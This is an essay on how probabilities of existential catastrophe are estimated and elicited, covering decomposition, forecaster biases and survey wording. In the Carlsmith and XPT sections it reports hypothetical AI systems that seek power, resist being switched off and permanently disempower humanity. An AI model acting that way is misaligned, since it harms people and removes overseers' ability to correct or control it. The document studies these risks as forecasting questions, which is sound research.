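The quickest method is holistic judgement, in which a person weighs everything they know at once and writes down a number. The economist Nicholas Stern did this in his 2006 review of climate change, because he needed a probability of human extinction to decide how much weight to give benefits in the distant future. Others, such as Halstead on climate change and Chapman on asteroids (both mentioned by Beard and colleagues), present plenty of evidence first but use no specific method to get from it to the final figure. They make that step in a single judgement, which nobody else can check.

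Even one person's judgement can vary widely. One of Samotsvety's forecasters reported that their estimate for AI varied between 0.2% and 20%, and considered polling themselves and taking the geometric mean of the answers. That would give about 2%, which is one of the six estimates the team published.

Structured elicitation is meant to improve a judgement before anyone records it. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and people with extreme answers have to justify them. Unlike Delphi, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Participants argue with one another directly, then give final estimates in private. The XPT was a large exercise of the same general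 kind, with teams and repeated forecasts.

An interviewer can strongly influence the estimates experts give. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. At first they tended to say this could never happen. He told them about other natural events that could be catastrophic, challenged them to name a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them imagine what properties such a disease would need. Their estimates then agreed reasonably well. Only one specialist still considered the event impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop such a disease. Manheim may have helped the specialists think about something they had dismissed too quickly, but an interviewer who pressed equally hard for reasons why a pandemic would burn out might have obtained lower figures.

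### Extending a record and building a model

For hazards with a history, an estimator can fit a curve to past events and extend it to much larger ones. The blogger titotal does this for terrorism, as a cautionary example, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the deaths followed a power law, meaning that the chance of an attack killing at least $x$ people is inversely proportional to a fixed power of $x$. Extending this curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within fifty years.

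The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the fifty years. The result depends on the estimator's belief that the line stays straight where there are no data and that future terrorists will resemble past ones, so the calculation is less objective than it looks.

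Even with good records of an event, an estimator may have to guess at its consequences. Samotsvety put the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859 at 4.1% to 11.3% per decade. The team then had to judge how likely such a storm was to kill a million people, and thought the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. That range spans a factor of 1,000, compared with less than three for the first estimate, which was based on a count of past storms. Baum notes more generally that estimating the probability of existential catastrophe requires analyzing both how likely the initial event is and how likely it is to be severe enough.

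Models represent the causes of an event instead of extending a trend. To build a fault tree, an engineer starts from the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures that must occur together, and adds those of failures that are each enough on their own, with a correction for overlap. Analysts have applied fault trees to nuclear war and to AI. The most elaborate models, such as those behind the UN climate panel's reports, combine a great deal of knowledge, but their builders did not design them to model catastrophes. When such a model produces an extreme result, experts have to judge whether the danger is real or the model is wrong.

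People who use the same model can reach very different estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and so did Ron Fouchier, who had done such research. Both sides multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Beard and colleagues. One source of such disagreement is how to use old accident records. Fouchier argued that estimates must allow for later general improvements in safety standards.

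### A ten-year estimate with three inputs

Decomposition means splitting an event into steps or cases and giving each a probability. The Samotsvety forecaster who answered 40% for AI reached that figure in this way. The inputs were the 0.4 chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, the 0.7 chance of a million deaths in a year if it arrived, and a 0.2 chance of as many deaths if it didn't. The total is

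$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.$$

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two alone.

| Input | Forecaster's value | Total if halved | Total if zero | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within ten years | 40% | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| A million deaths, given superintelligence | 70% | 26% | 12% | 44% |
| A million deaths, without superintelligence | 20% | 34% | 28% | 46% |

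Halving the 70% chance of a million deaths if superintelligence arrives lowers the total most, because 28 of the 40 percentage points depend on it. But the less conspicuous 20% chance of a million deaths without superintelligence does most to separate this forecaster from the colleagues who answered 1% and 2%, because it would keep the total at 20% even if superintelligence couldn't arrive in time. To reach 2%, a colleague has to lower that input and at least one of the others. For example, 5% for superintelligence, 20% for deaths if it arrives and 1% for deaths if it doesn't would give just under 2%.

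The 20% is high because the forecaster counted wars fought with AI. In the team's notes on war, a forecaster, probably the same one, again put the chance of superintelligence at about 40%, and gave a 60% chance of a war with a million deaths in a year if it arrived and 25% if it didn't. Together these figures give a 39% chance of such a war, almost the same as the total for AI. Much of the apparent forecast about runaway machines may therefore be about war between states. Nobody could have noticed this from the 40% total without the three inputs.

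### Carlsmith's argument in six steps

The best-known long decomposition is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose 5% estimate for existential catastrophe through AI by 2070 appeared earlier. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith worries that such systems would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and that people could permanently lose control of them.

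His argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before. The table shows the probabilities that Hadshar lists for the first four. It combines the last two into a single probability, which is the value that reduces the product from 14% to 5%.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
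| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5 and 6. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the loss is an existential catastrophe | About 37% | 5% |

In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Modest changes to his probabilities could have produced this increase. If he had raised each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46% in the third step, and left the sixth alone, the product would have doubled. He had described the original estimate as "highly-unstable" and said he gave numbers mainly because phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder for people to disagree productively.

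For a ten-year forecast, the first step changes most. If such systems have only a 20% chance of becoming possible within ten years, and Carlsmith's other original figures stay the same, the product is about 1.5%. Even this assumes that the remaining steps happen before the decade ends. The shorter horizon could raise or lower the probabilities of the later steps, because a late arrival would leave the systems little time to take over, but a very fast one would also leave people little time to correct their mistakes.

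### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, though Trump was leading the polls and went on to win. Silver divided the race into six stages, such as the early votes and the withdrawal of weaker candidates, and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying those six chances together gives about 1.6%.

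As titotal explains, Silver probably went wrong by neglecting the correlation between the stages. A candidate who survives the first three has shown strengths that will help in the next three, so the later probabilities should rise along the chain. Multiplication itself is not at fault. The probability that several events all happen is always the product of their conditional probabilities, however strongly the events are correlated:

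$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1}).$$

Judging the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument is psychologically difficult because a person must imagine a world in which the first four have already come true and AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith warns that people may not adjust their beliefs enough when they do this. Someone who answers as if in today's world will often give too low a figure, although damage on that scale could also provoke a strong response and make the fifth step less likely.

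Silver's case is weaker evidence against decomposition than it looks. A 2% forecast is not wrong merely because the event happens once, but Silver did come to think his forecast was too low. In May 2016 he wrote, as quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, rather than 2% or 5%. With six stages, that means a chance of about 70% at each stage instead of 50%. He also conceded, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, that he had not based the early forecasts on a statistical model. The poll analyst Sam Wang agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the lack of a real model was a mistake, and added that the data had clearly pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. If Wang is right, an undivided guess that ignored the polls would have failed too.

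Errors also compound along a chain, but how badly depends on whether they are independent. Suppose each of six inputs is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 11 if all the errors point the same way. Beard and colleagues note that multiplying all the upper or all the lower limits of the inputs exaggerates the uncertainty, since so many outliers rarely coincide. But a pessimist or an optimist may well err in the same direction at every step.

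Chains can also understate the danger by leaving out other routes to it. Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes that follow his six steps, and he says there are other ways to worry about AI. If his inputs are right, the total chance of an AI catastrophe is at least as high as his figure. The Samotsvety calculation avoids this error because its two cases, with and without superintelligence, together cover every possibility.

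The main argument for splitting the event into steps is that an undivided estimate relies on the same steps without stating them. A person who answers "1%" to a question about AI and extinction within ten years has taken some view on when dangerous AI will arrive and what it will do, but nobody can examine or dispute that view, perhaps not even the person who holds it. Titotal is sceptical of these estimates but agrees that splitting them is reasonable, because events that need several things to go a certain way are less likely. Someone who ignored the stages of a nomination race would have overrated earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, who rose quickly in the polls and soon faded. Giving both a divided and an undivided estimate is an easy check, because if they differ by a factor of ten, at least one of them needs more thought.

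### The reasons behind the XPT's forecasts about AI

The XPT's forecasts of extinction through AI were undivided, but the teams' summaries, which Hadshar collected, show some of the reasoning behind them.

Members with high forecasts stressed the speed of recent progress, which had often been faster than experts predicted. They thought AI might become able to improve itself and then advance very quickly. They argued that it could kill people with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies nobody has yet thought of. It might attack people to avoid being switched off, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing another goal. One team imagined a system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. These forecasters also expected safety research to lag behind and people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently.

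Members with low forecasts doubted that current methods would lead to general AI and recalled earlier bold predictions that had failed. Above all, they thought that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about 10,000 members. The XPT would have counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Another team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. The sceptics also expected armies to fight back, regulators to keep AI away from critical systems, and AI to help with defence and safety research. One team asked why an AI would fight over the earth when space holds far more resources.

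Over ten years, the arguments about timing matter most. If present methods can't produce general AI, most of the other arguments for high forecasts become irrelevant before 2036. Self-improvement matters because it could compress decades of progress into a few years. The difficulty of killing people in remote places also matters more when there is less time, but only for forecasts of extinction. Carlsmith's estimate is for a permanent loss of human power, which could happen even if everyone in those places survived. Whether an AI would prefer resources in space matters as much for 2100 as for the next decade. All the teams wrote in 2022, and their claims about the pace of progress are now more dated than their other arguments.

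The survey after the tournament shows how much the forecasts depended on timing. The AI experts who responded had given a median of 2% for extinction through AI by 2100. Asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they gave 6%. With the deadline extended to 2200, the experts' median rose only to 7%, while the superforecasters' rose from 1% to 3%. On these medians, the superforecasters placed about two thirds of the risk after 2100, even if the technology arrived by 2070. So they seem to have expected the technology to arrive later, and disaster to follow more slowly, than the experts did. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause.

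### Influences that are not arguments

People usually start from earlier estimates. MichaelA observes that a small 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom circulated for over a decade among people concerned about existential risk, and probably influenced his own choice of career. The survey was informal and had 13 participants, according to the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. MichaelA expected Ord's estimates to have a similar influence next. If ten people adjust their figures towards Ord's, their agreement adds little evidence beyond Ord's own figure.

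Deferring to someone who knows more can be sensible, and it can move estimates up or down, depending on who spoke first. There is an example in the team's notes, where one Samotsvety forecaster introduced the AI question with figures from Metaculus, including a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. We can only guess how far such figures shift the final answers. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who casually gives mirror bacteria a 5% chance of ending humanity, after which 5% becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

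Several influences tend to push estimates up. Worried people are more likely to enter the field, as the surveys of people working on existential risk suggested. Those who work in it may also like to believe they are saving humanity rather than just fixing software. Psychologists have shown that people overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, such as shark attacks after a shark film. Films about killer machines could have the same effect, known as the availability heuristic, on forecasts about AI. titotal adds what he calls humility bias. For example, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next fifty years, so they put the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

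Other influences push estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the past, and this normalcy bias leads many to ignore warnings of natural disasters. Some avoid frightening information altogether. The availability heuristic can also lower estimates, because nobody remembers a human extinction. People who build a dangerous technology for a living have a motive to think it safe, while people paid to worry about it have the opposite motive. Contempt for a strange question can also produce tiny numbers. When Samotsvety asked how likely it was that our world is a computer simulation that somebody will switch off, one forecaster wrote "I will add more zeros" and called the idea unfalsifiable.

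The evidence for most of these effects comes from research on other subjects. Experiments on availability, for example, show that the bias exists, but not that it has raised anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Titotal presents his whole list as guesses. Fear for one's reputation is better documented, and in the cases Beard and colleagues describe, it worked against high estimates. Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". Manheim's disease experts gave him their estimates but refused to let him quote them, because they thought merely discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

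## How far does the wording of the question change the answer?

In a survey that accompanied the XPT, changing the form of the question lowered the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked people to fill in X in "1-in-X".

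| How the institute asked | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, AI |
|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| As "1-in-X", after examples of rare events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Ratio of the two answers | 750,000 | 600,000 |

The 1 in 30 million figure is for extinction caused by AI alone. titotal quotes the passage from the institute's report correctly, but the summary after the quotation gives the figure as the probability of extinction from all causes.

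### 5% or 1 in 15 million?

The format and the examples changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about the cause. One expected the examples to matter more and offered a small bet. Another thought the format alone would be enough, because a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although they are the same. This reader thought many people only want to say "possible but extremely unlikely", and the number they choose depends on the format.

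The reader who offered the bet also suggested an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as the 0.00001% chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. The other would answer as 1 in X after seeing common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If only the group that saw rare events gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause.

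The lightning example probably had some influence. Anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than their own death by lightning has to write an X above 300,000, and the median answer was fifty times that. But one person's risk of death by lightning is a poor comparison for the risk of extinction, because an event can be very rare for each person and still happen often across humanity. If the 1 in 300,000 held worldwide, lightning would kill about 27,000 of the 8 billion people now alive.

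The fact that one median looks absurd doesn't make the other right. The 1 in 15 million does seem too low compared with other estimates. Hadshar lists the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes alone as 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. Someone who answers 1 in 15 million for all causes together must think natural extinction is at least 650 times less likely than that.

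A more general reason for doubt comes from *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. If an argument leads to a probability of one in a billion, that is the probability only if the argument is sound. Writing $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

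Suppose a respondent's reasoning puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 15 million, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the probability is 0.1%. The possibility of error alone adds 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times the original estimate. An estimate of 5% changes much less, proportionally, when possible error is included. Even if there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind it is worthless and the true risk is zero, the estimate falls only to 4.5%.

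This doesn't make 5% correct. The experts' median of 6% is close, but they also answered in percentages, so the format could partly explain the agreement.

### Why small probabilities move so easily

Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion and probably 5,000. Titotal uses this example to show how background knowledge limits mistakes, in this case to a range of about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit, so a person who has little idea of it can be wrong by almost any factor.

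A number that people happen to see can pull their answers towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment that titotal describes, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had stopped at a high number. Asking for a percentage may also anchor people, since most percentages in everyday life lie between 1 and 100 and figures such as 0.00001% are rare. People tend to see odds in connection with lotteries, where the chances of winning are tiny.

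People asked for a percentage can still answer below 1%, however. In the XPT's public survey, the median for extinction through AI by 2030 was 0.001%. But answers do cluster at 1%. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in an earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, while the median was around 15%. This is more than seven times the graduates' median of 2%, though the two surveys had different samples and perhaps different wording.

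*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers to the public, warns that people may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes this mistake when asked for a "1 in X" estimate could write a larger X to mean a higher risk.

An estimate can also come from ignorance of the subject. The person who gave the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of erupting within fifty years was treating 5% as the lowest probability one can give an unfamiliar event. That rule fails when applied repeatedly, because twenty unfamiliar and independent disasters at 5% each would imply a 64% chance of at least one within fifty years.

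Titotal finds similar reasoning in a forum post about the chance that someone maliciously diverts an asteroid into the earth this century. The poster thought an estimate below 1 in 10,000 would be overconfident. Titotal replies that very few people want to kill billions, that dozens or hundreds of them would have to cooperate, and that making an asteroid hit the earth is much harder than making it miss. Someone who knows little about asteroid deflection can still have good reasons to give a very small probability.

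Asking people about extinction may also raise their estimates, because the question makes them think about it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually ignore a tiny probability or treat it as zero, but give it too much weight when they have to think about the event. Manheim's interviews with disease specialists, who began by calling a billion deaths impossible, could have raised their estimates in this way.

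Part of the distortion arises because a probability can't be lower than zero. Someone whose considered view is 0.01% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only a hundredth of a point, so random mistakes raise a group's average. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review experiments in which people overestimated rare events and avoided answers close to 0 or 1. A few large mistakes change the median less than the average, but using the median doesn't help if most people err in the same direction.

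Some surveys ask people to divide 100% among several outcomes. A respondent with no opinion may spread the total evenly, which gives extinction 20% if it is one of five outcomes and 10% if it is one of ten. Respondents can also find it hard to make their answers add up to 100%. Han and Budescu analysed a survey in which the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters to divide their probability among ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment. About 5% of the completed answers didn't add up to 100%.

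Morris mentions an argument, made by some advocates of precaution, that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, we should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. Stan Pinsent, who commented on Morris's post, thinks the mistake usually goes the other way, because people seldom deal with risks of 0.000001% and so write 0.001% for anything that seems almost impossible. If he is right, the precautionary correction would make many estimates worse. We can't tell from the estimates alone whether he is right, because we don't know the true probabilities.

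### Do forecasters' answers fit together?

One can check whether a set of answers is coherent without knowing the true probabilities. For example, superforecasters' median probability for a nuclear war causing more than 800 million deaths by 2050 was 1.83% in the XPT, while their median for one causing more than 10 million deaths by 2045 was 1% in the 2024 study, so the larger disaster got the higher probability.

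The different end years explain part of the gap. If the yearly risk is constant, 1.83% over the XPT's 28 years is equivalent to roughly 1.4% over the later study's 21. The middle half of the estimates from the later study's 41 superforecasters ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%, so a somewhat different group could easily have had a median of 1.4%.

The small reversal is therefore weak evidence, but the lower threshold should have raised the figure considerably. Suppose one in three nuclear wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million. A 1.4% chance of the larger disaster would then imply about a 4% chance of the smaller one, well above the middle half of the later group's answers. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions could confirm that respondents pay too little attention to the number of deaths.

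The threshold for extinction may cause similar trouble. To bring the population below 5,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of 8 billion people. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, guesses that many XPT forecasters were actually thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. He suggests asking about several intermediate levels of loss. If he is right, the XPT's figures for extinction are higher than what the forecasters themselves believe.

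As another check, the next table shows the sum of the superforecasters' median risk estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes, divided by their median for all causes.

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| Extinction | 15% | 14% | 46% |

For global catastrophe, the three causes account for most of the total. Adding pathogens, for which estimates exist only for 2100, raises the share for that year to 88%, and unlisted causes could easily make up the rest. For extinction, adding pathogens raises the 2100 share only from 46% to 47%. The gap between the listed causes and the total is widest for extinction by 2030 and 2050, where the probabilities are smallest.

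These percentages could arise even if every individual's answers were coherent. When most people give tiny figures and a few give large ones for different causes, the median of their totals can exceed the sum of the medians for each cause. But people's use of round numbers for tiny probabilities could also produce the pattern, and we can't distinguish the two explanations without the individual answers.

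### How much does wording matter for experts?

The institute tried the 1-in-X format on the public, not on the XPT's participants. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on the participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between probabilities and odds. A reader agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than the public's millionfold drop could still be large. If the experts' estimates fell by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by three, the experts' 6% for extinction by 2100 would become 0.0006% and the superforecasters' 1% would become 0.001%, so the superforecasters would be the more worried group.

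In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers answered differently worded questions about extinction. The median was 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example. The organisers worried that this was ambiguous, so they put two questions that mentioned extinction explicitly to different respondents. The median was 5% for extinction through AI in general and 10% for extinction because humans fail to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, since a failure of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. But many answers lay near 5% or 10%, and a slightly different set of respondents could have moved either median from one to the other. Changing the description of the outcome therefore had at most a modest effect. All the answers were percentages, so the survey can't show the effect of using a different scale.

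Some evidence from medicine suggests that the scale matters to specialists. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on cancer of the oesophagus in which medical experts marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so few labels and seemed to space their marks to look attractive. The researchers also asked them to imagine a hundred patients and say how many would show a certain feature. This is easier to picture, but counting whole patients out of a hundred can't express a risk between zero and 1%. A third method used lotteries, which the experts often found hard to imagine because the situations were so rare or unethical.

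Definitions can also produce large differences. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the XPT's organisers had spent about six months on their definitions. In earlier writing about the risks of AI, they had found meanings ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. A precise definition helps only if people keep it in mind, and the answers about nuclear deaths give some reason to doubt that they do.

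An estimate that assumes some condition can differ greatly from an overall estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded AI development". Someone who gives this answer but sees only a 10% chance that development will go unimpeded, and no danger otherwise, has an overall estimate of 7%. The attendees had also chosen to come and had just heard the arguments, so the 70% doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

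Researchers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match in 2030. When it published the results in 2025, it presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win, rather than 55% likely to. After the criticism, the institute changed the wording of its report.

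### Better ways to ask

Morris says one method the institute was considering in 2023 was to compare extinction with known risks. Instead of naming a number, forecasters would say whether extinction is more or less likely than, for example, being struck by lightning. People may find this easier, but the choice of comparison can anchor their answers, as the 1-in-X experiment suggests. A fair list would cover the whole range of probabilities, from coin flips to lottery wins, and different people would start at different points on it.

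The experiment also gives some support to relative judgements. When the graduates were asked for percentages, their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes, and in the 1-in-X format it was 50%. The same ratio was 38% for the superforecasters and 50% for the experts. Ratios of medians are only rough, but the graduates' ratio hardly changed between formats, while their median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. A survey could therefore ask people to rank the causes before choosing numbers, although the ranking would not show how large the overall risk is.

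Pinsent suggests asking respondents to choose an order of magnitude first, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then to narrow the answer down. This prevents people from stopping at 1% just because it is the smallest familiar percentage, but the ranges could influence them too. If the list ended at 1 in 10,000, few people would say 1 in 10 million.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a probability in several ways, for example as 5% and as 5 out of every 100 people. A survey could do the same with each answer. Someone who wrote 5% would see "1 in 20", someone who wrote 1 in 15 million would see "0.000007%", and both could then revise their answers. If answers in the two formats still differed by a factor of a thousand, the researcher would at least know not to rely on either.

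Pinsent also proposes showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics would be told that these answers make natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and asked whether they meant this. Such checks can remove contradictions, but a person's answers can be consistent with one another and still each be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

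Instead of changing the question, a researcher can correct the answers afterwards. Han and Budescu discuss a formula that turns a stated probability $p$ into

$$p' = \frac{p^\gamma}{p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma}.$$

A value of $\gamma$ above 1 moves answers away from 50% and towards 0 or 1. In a tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters on geopolitical questions, such a correction improved the combined forecasts. For tiny probabilities, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer of 60% becomes 69%, but 5% becomes 0.28% and 1% becomes 0.01%. Researchers choose $\gamma$ by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, and the best value varies by subject. For the economic forecasts that Han and Budescu studied, the median of the best values was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, which means that many of those forecasts needed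 to move towards 50%. There is no record of outcomes for extinction, so researchers cannot choose a value for it this way.

Researchers need rare events with known probabilities to find out which methods work. Karger noted that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. According to Morris, the institute therefore planned to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the correct answer. Such a test could show whether forecasters can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million and which format helps them most, but not whether they understand nuclear war or AI well enough to apply that skill.

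## Can an event without precedent be given a probability at all?

The decade from 2026 to 2036 will happen only once, so no one can count how often it ends in disaster, as a researcher could by running a simulated decade ten thousand times. Frequentists base a probability on how often something happens, so a strict frequentist would say that "there is a 2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2036" is neither true nor false. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes a blunter, everyday version of this complaint, in which one person gives a future event a 20% chance and another replies that the first just made the number up.

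Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, are the best-known critics of such estimates for AI. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they call the whole idea of estimating the probability of this risk "not meaningful". They took a more moderate position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. There they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, but object that the existing estimates for AI are too unreliable and too poorly justified for a government to act on.

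### Frequencies, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their essay with an invented forecast. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on earth within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They argue that a forecaster trying to convince a sceptic can appeal to past frequencies, a theory of how the event comes about, or their own judgement.

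An estimate from past frequencies is reliable to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. The resemblance is close for car accidents. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for setting a price. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that kill many people as comparisons for extinction through AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it, and those are the main things a forecaster doesn't know.

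A theory can replace past cases if it describes the process well enough to derive the probability. For example, astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computation a human-level system needs by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. This assumption is far less certain than the physics of asteroids, and even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the system.

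Someone who has neither frequencies nor a theory may still deserve trust because of their record, like an experienced doctor whose hunches have usually been right. But the record has to come from similar questions. Someone who has called many elections correctly would not convince anyone that aliens had landed just by saying so. No forecaster has a record on human extinction, and good scores on ordinary questions are almost no help in judging whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers. The critics conclude that the published numbers are guesses, and they point out that the guesses vary widely. The middle half of the estimates from the XPT's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% for extinction through AI by 2100.

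The last step in the critics' argument is political. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly released AI models would burden the companies and users who benefit from them, so the government owes them an explanation, and only the forecaster could supply it. Without this political premise, the argument would show only that the estimates are poor, and a poor estimate can still be the best one available. The critics do not object to forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them for private decisions.

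The argument has less force against some parts of a ten-year estimate than against others. There is plenty of data for forecasting whether AI will reach a given level of ability by 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think such forecasts are worthwhile. But we have neither the frequencies nor the theory to estimate whether a very capable system would then escape control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. The argument therefore applies mainly to the last four of Carlsmith's six steps.

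### Numbers for events that happen once

Scott Alexander gives a full defence of such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues in part that percentages can express differences that words miss. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but the second would require new laws of physics. A percentage lets a speaker distinguish the two, or distinguish a 5% chance of a Mars landing from a 25% chance, which a space agency might treat quite differently. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, made the same point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that people make claims about the future all the time, and that when they use a word such as "negligible", others can't dispute the number they have in mind because they don't know it.

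They are right about this, but reporting a belief more exactly doesn't make it better founded. Alexander's stronger argument is that if a forecast works in every way like a probability, there is no reason to call it anything else. Suppose Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Of the events to which the team gives 17%, about 17% happen. Other skilled forecasters would arrive at a similar figure. The team revises the number sensibly as news comes in, and an oil trader who used it would earn more than one who used a random number.

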